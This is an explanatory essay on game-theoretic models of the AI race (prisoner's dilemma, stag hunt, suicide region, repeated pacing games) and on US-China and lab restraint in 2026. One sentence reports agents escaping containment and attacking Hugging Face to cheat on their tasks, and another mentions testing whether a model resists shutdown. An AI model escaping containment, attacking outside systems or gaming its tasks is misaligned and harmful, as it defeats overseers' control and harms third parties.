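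In Gan's model, if every lab immediately published its capability findings, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. None could get ahead, and each would take into account all the hazard its research added to the shared frontier. In the 2013 model, a single leak that erases the leader's lead also erases its safety margin, since *d*/*e* is 0 when *d* is 0. The results differ because either team can still get ahead by cutting corners after a single leak, while permanent and immediate publication prevents this. Real releases are late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read them too.

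### What audits can do without a speed limit

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six companies promised safety controls and audits but did not agree to limit their speed. The accord does not change the prize or the share of the hazard that each lab counts, so the hurdle stays at 0.0825 and the race does not slow down.

The audits could still lower the risk by leading to more safety work. Suppose they raise safety research at every lab from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power. The labs respond by raising capability research from 50 per cent to the remaining 75, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent. Under a common rule, the same safety effort would lower it to 4 per cent. Suppose instead that the audits make safety research a quarter more productive. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 63 per cent if the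 labs kept the same pace, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66 per cent. Across the cases Gan tries, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the benefit.

A fall from 75 to 54 per cent would be a large gain for a voluntary agreement. But the accord does not require it, and the 25 per cent is Gan's illustration rather than a forecast. Gan does not judge how well the audits would work. If an auditor could hold back a dangerous model, the audits would also limit speed, and this calculation would no longer apply.

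### When safety work pays for itself

All these results assume a trade-off between safety and speed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) assumes that racers give up some safety for an advantage, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) asserts that AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety. But skipping a precaution does not always give a developer an advantage or make AGI faster and easier to build.

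A small change to the 2013 model shows how much depends on the cost. Let each unit of safety cost *c* units of speed instead of one. To overtake, the follower must now cut its safety below *s* − *d*/*c*, and the same steps as before give the leader a safety level of

*d* / (*c* × *e*).

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, halving what a developer gives up for each unit of safety raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. Reducing it to 40 per cent of the original amount allows the leader to be completely safe. Safety methods that require less sacrifice can therefore do as much good as a longer lead or a friendlier rival, although Gan's results suggest that developers would use part of the gain to go faster.

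For some safety work, *c* may be zero or negative, so developers have a commercial reason to do it even in a fierce race. A company that wants to sell an AI agent to a bank must stop the agent from inventing figures or making unrequested payments, and the same work removes some dangerous behaviour. Guarding a model against theft protects the public from misuse by thieves and also protects the developer's lead over its rivals. Emery-Xu and his co-authors cite a model by Stafford and others in which safety and research progress are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more worthwhile.

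Safety is most likely to be profitable when customers can see the difference before they buy, or when the developer itself soon bears the cost of a failure. Liability law and insurance can make it profitable to prevent more kinds of failure. They add less incentive to prevent a catastrophe, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth, however many people are harmed. A race makes developers more likely to skip precautions that slow them down and earn nothing. For example, a developer might spend six months checking whether its model would resist being shut down, find nothing wrong, and have a product that looks the same to its customers.

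## Which game the United States and China are playing

Whether the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on how the prize for coming first compares with the danger that racing adds. Researchers who have modeled this comparison mathematically disagree about the result, mainly because they assume different things about what the rival will do.

### Weighing the prize against the risk

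*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from RAND, where Wohlstetter and Schelling had worked on nuclear strategy, models the race as a game between two countries. Each chooses once between a cautious pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. The model assumes that one of them will build AGI. The country that builds it first gets A, and the other gets B, the value of adopting AGI that someone else developed. If both move at the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If one or both accelerate, both countries lose c, which represents the added danger of misuse, loss of control or war.

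Let A be 10, B be 4 and x be 0.3. Two cautious countries each expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, and two that accelerate each expect 7 − c. A country that accelerates alone comes first 70 per cent of the time, so it expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 − c = 8.2 − c. Its cautious rival expects 5.8 − c.

| | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate alone | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Both cautious | 7 | 7 |
| Both accelerate | 6 | 5 |
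| Cautious alone | 4.8 | 3.8 |

When c is 1, the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 2, neither country wants to accelerate if the other is cautious, so mutual caution is stable and the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and her co-authors call a coordination game. The border lies at 1.2. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

The left side is the extra chance of winning that a country gains by accelerating alone, multiplied by how much better it is to come first than second. If x were 0.45, so that acceleration hardly improved the odds, the border would fall to 0.3. If second place were worth 6 instead of 4, the border would fall to 0.8, and mutual caution would be stable even if c were 1.

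Today's AI products suggest that coming second may not be so bad. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites data indicating that some Chinese models can handle about 75 per cent of the engineering tasks on one platform at around a fifth of the cost of American models. AGI could be different if its first owner used it to stop others from catching up.

Even when c is 2, a country that expects its rival to accelerate does better by accelerating too, because it loses c either way. Acceleration then brings 5 rather than 3.8, and this difference of 1.2 is the same however large c is. But with a larger c, each side needs less confidence that the other will be cautious. By the earlier formula for stag hunts, caution is the better choice if the rival is cautious with a probability above 1.2/c, which is 60 per cent when c is 2 and 10 per cent when c is 12.

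Abraham and her co-authors consider chicken unrealistic here, but only because their cost, c, is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Suppose one accelerating country creates a cost of 1 and two create a cost of 2.5. Each country then gets 4.5 from a mutual race, less than the 4.8 it would get by staying cautious while the other accelerates, so the game is chicken. They acknowledge that such a change would alter the game. They also present a second model, in which the countries choose repeatedly and earn income before AGI arrives.

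### Whether to build at all

The RAND model takes it for granted that somebody will build AGI. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* asks instead whether a country would build a superintelligence if its rival did not. Let winning be worth W, let doom cost D, and let r be the chance that the builder loses control. If nobody builds, both sides get 0. A side that builds alone expects

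(1 − r) × W − r × D,

which is less than 0 when

r > W/(W + D).

Above this threshold, mutual restraint is stable. The threshold is 50 per cent if doom is as bad as winning is good. It falls to 10 per cent if doom is 9 times as bad, as in the earlier example, and to 1 per cent if doom is 99 times as bad, as it was for the cautious government that kept the shared lead.

The formula contains nothing about the rival. To find out whether it is in a prisoner's dilemma, a government has to ask how much risk it would accept to win the prize if it had no rivals.

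The post responds to the writer Hunter Ash, who claimed that restraint cannot work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". That is correct only for someone who thinks doom would be no worse than winning would be good. The post notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and it concludes that cooperation with China should be possible by their estimates.

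That conclusion also requires them to think doom at least 9 times as bad as winning is good. One reader of the post objected that they may not, because a superintelligence might cure ageing. A leader who otherwise expects to die of old age could then think winning is better than doom is bad. If winning were twice as good as doom is bad, the threshold would be 67 per cent. The author replied that this might influence company heads but probably not governments. If so, a company head and a president could agree on the risk and still be playing different games.

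### The trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) attributes two beliefs to advocates of an American race to superintelligence. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that states understand this and care above all about survival. The paper argues that anyone who holds these beliefs should expect a race to be extremely dangerous.

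A rival that expected an American AI project to produce a decisive advantage might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was complete. It would have no reason to attack if it was unaware of the project's importance, if the project stayed secret, or if it thought it could win the race itself. But advocates of the race assume that the rival does understand the project's importance, secrecy is unlikely for so large a project, and a rival that could win the race means that the United States might lose. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of it might be able to overthrow American democracy, which the race was supposed to protect.

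Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a *trust dilemma*, another name for a stag hunt. In their example, each side gets 10 from mutual restraint, 2 from racing alone, 1 from a mutual race and 0 from holding back alone. Their payoff table matches these values only if the column player's number comes first. With these numbers, restraint has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the rival holds back is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. This supports their claim that an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect.

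In another, less reassuring example, the United States is 90 per cent sure it could control a superintelligence. It thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. Building therefore gives a 90 per cent chance of avoiding the worst outcome, compared with 80 per cent for holding back, so the United States builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too.

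The two examples differ because in the first, holding back alone is only slightly worse than a mutual race, whereas the second treats a Chinese victory as no better than extinction. In the second example, the required confidence that China will also hold back equals the chance that the country's own project would go well. If war, loss of control and a coup at home together reduced that chance to 50 per cent, 50 per cent confidence would be enough. The checks on China can therefore be less reliable when the project is more dangerous.

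Katzke and Futerman address their argument to people who expect AI to give a decisive advantage. Someone who thinks AI will strengthen armies gradually, with rivals keeping up, can reject the argument but also has less reason to hurry. Katzke and Futerman oppose a race for superintelligence, but they do not object to the United States keeping a general lead in technology.

### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

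In their moratorium paper, a preprint of May 2026, Roussel and colleagues calculate when a pause serves a state's own interest. They set the value of a safe victory at 1 and measure the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, on the same scale. In their model, a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, while a pausing state that wins has safe AI. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but by less when luck plays a larger part.

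For two equally capable states, a winner-takes-all prize and little luck, the formulas in the paper's appendix give two thresholds. If C is below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, which Roussel and his co-authors call the world of Trust. Above 8.9, each state pauses regardless of what the other does, which they call Safe Harmony. With twice as much luck, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

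In this model, a state can do better by pausing while its rival races, if catastrophe is bad enough. Pausing gives it an 18 per cent chance of winning, compared with an even chance if it races. But a victory by the pausing state would be safe, so pausing lowers the overall chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 per cent.

This also shows that the model's "moratorium" means careful development rather than a ban, because someone eventually builds a superintelligence even when both states pause. The threshold of 1.6 therefore applies only to careful development. The forum post's formula is a better guide to a ban. Under that formula, with a 15 per cent risk, mutual restraint is stable only if catastrophe is more than 5.7 times as bad as victory is good.

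The results change if one state has a large lead, such as an 88 per cent chance of winning if both race. For values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and his co-authors call Subversion. Pausing lowers the leader's chance of winning to 62 per cent, but it accepts this for the sake of safety. The laggard joins the pause only if C is above 3.6. If the United States is well ahead, an agreement may therefore depend more on Beijing's fear of a catastrophe than on Washington's.

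Roussel and his co-authors believe states' estimates of C are rising. They cite expert statements, opinion polls, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and the network of AI safety institutes that governments agreed to form in May 2024. These are signs of concern, but a government can set up an institute and still care more about winning than about avoiding disaster. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe.

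### The "suicide region"

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first published in December 2025, comes to the opposite conclusion. Let AGI be worth V to the state that deploys it first, let it be safe with probability π, and let a catastrophe cost each state D. Deployment costs I. If the winner takes everything, the two states expect

Leader: π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Follower: −(1 − π) × D.

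The catastrophe term cancels out, as described earlier, so leading is better whenever π × V is greater than I.

Suppose V is 100, π is 0.8, D is 1,000 and I is 10. The leader expects 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, and the follower expects −200. Each state would therefore rather deploy first, even though it expects a heavy loss. If D were 10,000, the leader would expect −1,930 and the follower −2,000, so leading would still be better by 70.

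With D at 1,000, leading beats following once V exceeds 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only once V exceeds 262.5. Between these values, in what the paper calls the "suicide region", states deploy at an expected loss. A worse catastrophe widens this region. If D rises to 10,000, the upper limit rises to 2,512.5 while the lower one stays at 12.5.

But it is also possible that neither state deploys and both get 0. The paper uses 0 to test whether deployment is worthwhile, but not as an outcome the two states could reach together. If we add this outcome, and assume that in a mutual race each state is equally likely to be leader or follower, the payoffs are as follows.

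| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Neither deploys | 0 |
| Race alone | −130 |
| Both race | −165 |
| Hold back alone | −200 |

This game is a stag hunt, in which restraint is the better choice if the rival is more than 21 per cent likely to hold back. The game is also a stag hunt everywhere in the suicide region. Leading is better than following there, so a state races if its rival does, but the payoff from leading is below 0, so a state holds back if its rival does. If deployment carries no penalty of its own, the region's upper limit is equivalent to the forum post's threshold.

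The two conclusions therefore rest on different assumptions about the rival. Abraham, Katzke and their co-authors treat the rival's restraint as possible, while the suicide-region paper takes the rival's acceleration as given. That paper attributes the difference to timing, since the RAND model describes the time before a race begins and its own model describes a race already under way.

Both countries are developing AI quickly, which supports the paper's assumption. But restraint is pointless only against a rival that would race in any case, not against one that races because it expects a race. When von Neumann called for an attack on the Soviet Union, he assumed it would race whatever the United States did. The paper partly relies on the same assumption when it contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons. It gives a state that refrains from a nuclear attack a payoff of about 0, because its enemy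 refrains too, but it assumes that if a state refrains from deploying AGI, its rival will deploy it anyway.

The paper's better reason for the contrast is that a country that waits while its rival builds AGI may have no second strike. Misplaced trust is therefore more dangerous, and a country needs to know early whether its rival is holding back. A credible threat to sabotage the rival's project might partly make up for the lack of a second strike.

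The models also differ on whether one side's caution reduces the danger when the other races. In the RAND model it does not, because both countries lose c even if the cautious one comes first. If they lost c only when the country that came first had accelerated, caution against an accelerating rival would be worth 5.8 − 0.7c and accelerating too would be worth 7 − c. Caution would then be the better reply whenever c exceeded 4, much as a state in the moratorium paper pauses alone once C exceeds 8.9.

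Confidence in its own safety work gives a state more reason to race. The suicide-region paper adds a "saviour premium" to the value of winning for a state that thinks its AI would be safer than its rival's. If the state puts its own chance of success at 85 per cent and its rival's at 80, and D, the loss from a catastrophe, is 1,000, then winning is worth an extra 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. The premium grows with D, so a state that fears catastrophe more has a stronger reason to race. Both states have this reason if each thinks its own work is safer, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

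Sharing the prize would weaken the incentive to be first. With the numbers above, the follower would have to receive about 49 per cent of the prize for the states to wait until the expected gain from deployment outweighed the expected loss to both of them. Less sharing is needed in the RAND model, where, with c at 1, raising the second country's payoff from 4 to 6 made mutual caution stable. It would not, however, stop a race in which each side already expected the other to accelerate.

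A serious but limited accident would help to show which account is closer to the truth. The suicide-region paper predicts that it would not slow the race, because the size of the danger does not affect the decision to deploy. In the RAND model, an accident that convinced both governments that c was 2 rather than 1 would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The suicide-region paper points out that the race sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction. This is consistent with its model, but also with governments not believing the experts. A plain-language version of the argument, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, claims that Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe. If they do not, their behaviour can be explained without a suicide region.

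### When the two sides see different risks

The RAND model assumes that both governments see the same c. If one instead thinks c is 1 and the other thinks it is 2, with A, B and x as before, the less worried government accelerates whatever its rival does. The more worried one would prefer mutual caution, which is worth 7 to it, but it knows that its rival will accelerate. It then gets 5 by accelerating and only 3.8 by being cautious, so it accelerates too. It would still accelerate if it came to believe that c was 200, for the same reason that the catastrophe term cancels out in the suicide-region paper.

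Warnings that persuade only one government therefore do not stop the race in this model. But the less worried government would gain only 0.2 by accelerating against a cautious rival (7.2 rather than 7). The more worried government could offer it a concession worth slightly more than that, such as better access to chips, in exchange for staying cautious. The more worried government would benefit from this deal as long as the concession reduced its own payoff by less than the 2 it would lose in a mutual race.

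A race can start even if both governments see the same danger. If both think c is 2, each will hold back only if it is more than 60 per cent sure that the other will too. Suppose Washington thinks there is an even chance that Beijing sees a c of only 1. Washington can then be at most 50 per cent sure of Beijing's caution, so it accelerates. Beijing sees or expects this and accelerates too. Abraham and her co-authors therefore argue that the two countries need common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each knows the other's assessment and knows that the other knows its own.

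### What Trump and Xi have said

Donald Trump has spoken mostly about winning. Kumari quotes him as saying in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins". According to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he said on 13 September that he worried about losing the American edge over China and that winning would help address AI's risks. This is close to the reasoning behind the saviour premium.

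Trump was a little more cautious at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. He said AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that he also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". On 4 December he spoke again of winning. Life.ru's *Трамп заявил о превосходстве США над Китаем в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026) reports that he called the microchip the most powerful weapon in the world and said that whoever first achieved superiority in AI would win the technological race.

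Xi Jinping talks more about cooperation. In Shanghai in July, he said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). When he met Trump on 19 November, he said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to China's state news agency, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

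The two leaders have some common ground. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that in September the two governments had also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. Before the summit, Bessent said the talks aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models and set up a direct channel for warnings of serious incidents. He added that neither side should have illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

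In the RAND model's terms, Trump's remarks suggest a large A − B and a small c, which would make the contest a prisoner's dilemma. They could also indicate deadlock. If he thinks faster development brings more benefit than danger, his c is negative, and he prefers a mutual race to mutual caution. Abraham and her co-authors call a negative c implausible, but a president who considers AI "almost completely good" may have one. He would then gain nothing from a treaty to slow down, whatever China promised.

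Xi's remarks fit a government that fears losing control of AI. They also fit a government that is behind and would gain if rules slowed the front-runner or if the front-runner shared its technology. Aumann's argument about promises implies that they would even fit a government that secretly intended to race. The forum post mentions that Xi has referred to "loss of control", but its author admits that outsiders can't easily interpret the reference.

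Actions are better evidence than words because they require giving something up. The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI* reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China in the week of the summit. Washington evidently values its lead enough to give up sales. But the restrictions do not show whether it would keep racing if China stopped, as it would in a prisoner's dilemma but not in a stag hunt.

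Neither leader speaks for everyone in his country. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Amodei favours pacing development but thinks that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. According to Kumari, he also thinks the incentive to break a broad agreement on speed could be enormous. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more can believe this without contradiction if he values winning highly or suspects that Chinese leaders see a much smaller risk.

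### Whether talk of a race helps to create one

Critics say that leaders who talk of winning may bring about the race they describe. Katzke and Futerman cite Amodei's 2024 proposal that democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. They argue that such language gives China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security.

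The RAND model shows how this could happen. Suppose that both countries think c is 2 and that China is 70 per cent sure of American caution, which is more than the 60 per cent it needs. If a speech about winning lowers that confidence to 50 per cent, China accelerates. The United States then has to accelerate as well, even if the speech was only meant for American voters. Such talk may also persuade China that coming first is worth 15 rather than 10. In that case, the value of c that separates the two games rises from 1.2 to 2.2. Because c is only 2, China now faces a prisoner's dilemma instead of a stag hunt, and would accelerate even if Washington convinced it that the United States would be cautious.

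The objection is strongest if the countries start in a stag hunt. If they are already in a prisoner's dilemma, both will race whatever anyone says. Those who favour racing can add that Chinese officials judge American intentions by chip exports and data centres rather than speeches, so softer words would not reassure them. Katzke and Futerman quote the rhetoric but do not show that it changed any decision in Beijing. Its effect there may be small, particularly compared with that of export restrictions, which China would notice even if no American leader mentioned a race.

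## Whether rival developers can slow down without an enforcer

In most of the models so far, each side chooses once. Real developers choose again with every training run, so a company that speeds up this year may face a faster rival next year. That prospect can keep both sides from speeding up, even in a prisoner's dilemma with no court or government to enforce an agreement.

### How the threat of a race can prevent one

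In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a developer gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 1 for holding back alone. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ that the two developers will play another. Both follow a strategy called the *grim trigger*, which means pacing until the other races and then racing forever. A developer that keeps pacing expects

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

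If it races instead, it gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, which comes to

4 + 2δ/(1 − δ).

Two developers can both slow down without an enforcer if each threatens to race in every later round once the other has raced. Suppose a developer gets 4 in a round when it alone races, 3 when both pace themselves, 2 when both race, and less than 2 when it alone paces. If there is always an 80 per cent chance of another round, pacing is worth an expected total of 15 and racing is worth 12. Pacing is at least as good as racing whenever that chance is 50 per cent or more. The threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that will race from now on.

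The *folk theorem* extends this result to other games. Roughly, if players are patient enough and the game has no known end, they can sustain any average payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others could force on it. That minimum is von Neumann's minimax value, which is 2 in this game. Lasting restraint is therefore possible but not guaranteed, because racing in every round is also an equilibrium.

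If both developers know which round is the last, they will race from the start. Both race in the last round because no later round remains in which to punish them. Since they will race then anyway, the threat of racing can't deter a breach in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. The grim trigger, under which a single breach leads to permanent racing, also makes an agreement vulnerable to mistakes. If there is a 2 per cent chance each month that one developer mistakes the other's ordinary work for a breach, the chance that pacing lasts three years is only 48 per cent. A milder threat may be enough. When another round is always 90 per cent likely, the threat of two rounds of racing followed by a return to pacing will deter a breach, because the developer that breaks the agreement gains 1 and then loses an expected 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71.

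### When AGI ends the game

After AGI arrives, there may be no later round in which to punish anyone. Abraham and colleagues allow for this in the second model of their RAND paper. In each round, there is a probability *p* that AGI does not arrive, in which case the two countries collect interim returns from the AI they already have and choose again. If AGI does arrive, they get the payoffs of the one-shot game and play stops.

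Let the interim return be C for each country if both are cautious, D for each if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone. If the countries choose a pace at the start and keep to it, mutual caution is an equilibrium when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c) < C − F.

With the earlier values of A = 10, B = 4, x = 0.3 and c = 1, the long bracket is 0.2. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in a round, caution must yield at least 0.022 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, caution must yield at least 0.2 more. If accelerating alone yields more than caution before AGI arrives, these countries cannot sustain caution with fixed strategies, however distant AGI is.

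They can do better with a grim trigger. Leaving the interim returns aside, the condition in the RAND paper reduces to

c > (1 − *p*) × (0.5 − x) × (A − B).

A country that breaks the agreement has better odds of coming first only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. Once the rival responds, both accelerate, so the country that broke the agreement loses c no matter when AGI arrives. In the one-shot game, mutual caution was stable only if c was above 1.2. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, c only has to be above 0.12.

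A round lasts as long as a country needs to notice a breach and respond. Suppose the chance of AGI is 30 per cent a year. If each country learns what the other is doing once a year, c must exceed 0.36. If each learns every month, the chance of AGI arriving before it can respond is about 3 per cent, and c need only exceed 0.035.

Interim returns matter more the less likely AGI is to arrive soon. As *p* approaches 1, a grim trigger works if C is greater than D, meaning that the countries earn more while both are cautious than while both accelerate. For companies, this may be true in the short run. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Only 27 per cent of this went on serving paying customers, and the rest went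 on training, research, free users and other things. Slowing down would save some of that money. But research produces the models that customers will pay for next year, so over a longer period D could be greater than C.

The RAND model also keeps *p* the same in every round and at either pace, though Abraham and her co-authors acknowledge that the chance of AGI could rise as knowledge accumulates. If c is 1 and both countries know that AGI will arrive in a particular round, both will accelerate in that round, and cooperation unravels as it can in other games with a known end. If c were above 1.2, the game would be a stag hunt and cooperation would not unravel. Uncertainty about the date of AGI therefore helps cooperation, and developers who become confident that AGI is months away have less reason to keep an agreement.

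### Two firms and a safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms compete with no finish line. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a complete pause) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, and the *frontier* is the leading firm's capability. Safety research and institutions advance at a constant rate *g* between 0 and 1, and the level they have reached is the *safety threshold*. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier passes it, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed *g*.

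A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is greater than β. Let *r* be the rate at which firms discount future profits, and suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. If the firms start level at the threshold and their current profit is 1, the values of pacing together and racing together are

Pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))

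Racing: 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ).

Racing together makes profits grow faster but adds the hazard. Pacing together pays more when its denominator is smaller, which means

λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β).

For example, let one unit of capability be a year's progress at full speed, with α = 0.6, β = 0.4, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.3. Both firms then prefer mutual pacing if the hazard is above 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 a year, or about a 10 per cent chance of disaster each year.

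This condition covers only what the firms prefer jointly, which is not enough to sustain pacing in a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh show separately that in their model joint pacing becomes an equilibrium at the same hazard level. Below that level, either firm can do better by racing forever, whatever its rival does, so no threat can keep it pacing. Above it, a grim trigger can sustain pacing because each firm sees the other speed up and responds at once. A firm that speeds up first therefore gains no lead and ends up with the lower payoff of a mutual race.

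Racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard reaches (1 − *g*)α, which is 0.3 in the example. Suppose a leader at the threshold faces a rival that will race regardless. By pacing until the rival catches up, the leader avoids the hazard for a while but gives up 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 a year in profit growth. If both firms slow down, each loses the same 0.3 but gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 back because its rival is slower too. Each firm's net loss is then 0.1 a year, a third of what it would lose by slowing down alone.

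| Hazard a year | Value of mutual pacing | Value of mutual racing | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 6.7 | Only racing |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3.3 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.4 | 5 | 2 | Only pacing |

In the middle row, the firms are in something like a stag hunt.

Faster progress in safety favours pacing, because firms give up less growth by staying at the threshold. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two limits fall from 0.1 and 0.3 to 0.04 and 0.12. Fiercer rivalry can also make pacing easier to sustain. If β is 0.55 instead of 0.4, most of what a firm gains by racing is a loss to the other firm, and joint pacing becomes an equilibrium at a hazard of only 0.025. Patience, which is central to the folk theorem, doesn't affect either limit while the hazard is constant. If the hazard grows as the frontier moves further beyond safety, patient firms have more reason to pace. Firms that cared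 about the people a disaster would harm, and not just their own lost profits, would also pace at lower hazards.

These results apply to firms that start level with each other at the threshold. If the frontier is already past the threshold, the danger continues during a pause until safety catches up. With a hazard of 0.2, two level firms would pause only if they had raced past the threshold for less than about 0.8 years, which would mean a pause of up to 1.6 years. So firms that could keep an agreement to pause today may be unable to keep one after another year of racing.

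Pacing may also require the leader to wait. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, a firm that is behind races until it draws level, and both firms pace only after that. They think their results might apply to the United States and China, but an American government that wants to keep its lead would find it hard to let China catch up.

Firms that trust each other might agree on something more dangerous than pacing. If α is greater than *r* + λ and both racing and pacing are equilibria, they can do better by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. That condition holds in the example with a hazard of 0.2.

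Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful than the RAND researchers, partly because in their model a lead increases profits but never ends the contest. A firm that expects AGI to give it a permanent victory has more to gain by breaking away than α and β allow for.

### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

Now suppose that each firm sees its rival's models only when the rival deploys them, after a fixed lag *L*. A firm can race in secret during the lag and gain a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) before its rival responds. With a lag of six months and *g* at 0.5, the lead equals three months of full-speed progress. If the rival then races too, the lead stays the same size, and the firm that cheated keeps the extra profit until a disaster occurs.

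Fudenberg and Koh give the formula for the longest lag at which pacing is still an equilibrium. With the numbers above, the formula gives the following result.

| Hazard a year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.105 | 6 weeks |
| 0.12 | 6 months |
| 0.2 | 2.9 years |
| 0.3 or more | Any |

When the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile, pacing holds only if firms learn of a breach within weeks. Real lags can be longer. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, cites Amodei as writing that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. If firms took four months to learn of a breach, pacing would hold in this example only at hazards above about 0.113.

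Holding back a finished model keeps the public safer from it but lengthens the period in which rivals cannot see what its developer has achieved. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk said that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If companies only withheld capabilities, their rivals would have to guess how fast the research was going.

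The model probably understates the danger of hidden work, because in it only deployed systems can cause a disaster. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a contained environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks.

### What the developers did in 2026

Restraint is *unilateral* if a developer slows down regardless of what its rivals do, *conditional* if it slows down only when they also slow down, and *joint* if several developers accept a common limit. American companies tried or proposed all three in 2026.

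| Date | Step | Kind of restraint | Limits speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic narrows its promise to pause | Unilateral promise becomes conditional | Less than before |
| June | Anthropic offers to slow down if every rival does | Conditional | Not yet |
| August, September | OpenAI pauses some training | Unilateral | Temporarily |
| 12 September | Anthropic promises access for outside evaluators, and OpenAI follows | Unilateral, then matched | No |
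| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Joint | No |
| 22 November | OpenAI's chief scientist proposes a common limit | Joint | If adopted |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a training delay | Unilateral | For at least six weeks |

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company would now do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Fudenberg and Koh's model partly supports this change. In the model, the danger depends on how advanced the leading AI is, so a leader can reduce it by stopping, but a firm that is level with a rival cannot if the rival continues. However, the old promise might have reassured rivals that at least one competitor would hold back, and in a stag hunt such reassurance makes cooperation more likely.

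Anthropic's June offer has a different weakness. If every company promises to slow down once all the others have, they can all keep their promises and go on racing. A grim trigger avoids this problem because it begins with slowing down, but someone still has to take the risk of going first. Scientific American reports that Anthropic planned to spend the following months bringing together governments, researchers and rival companies to work out whether a coordinated slowdown was practical. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown.

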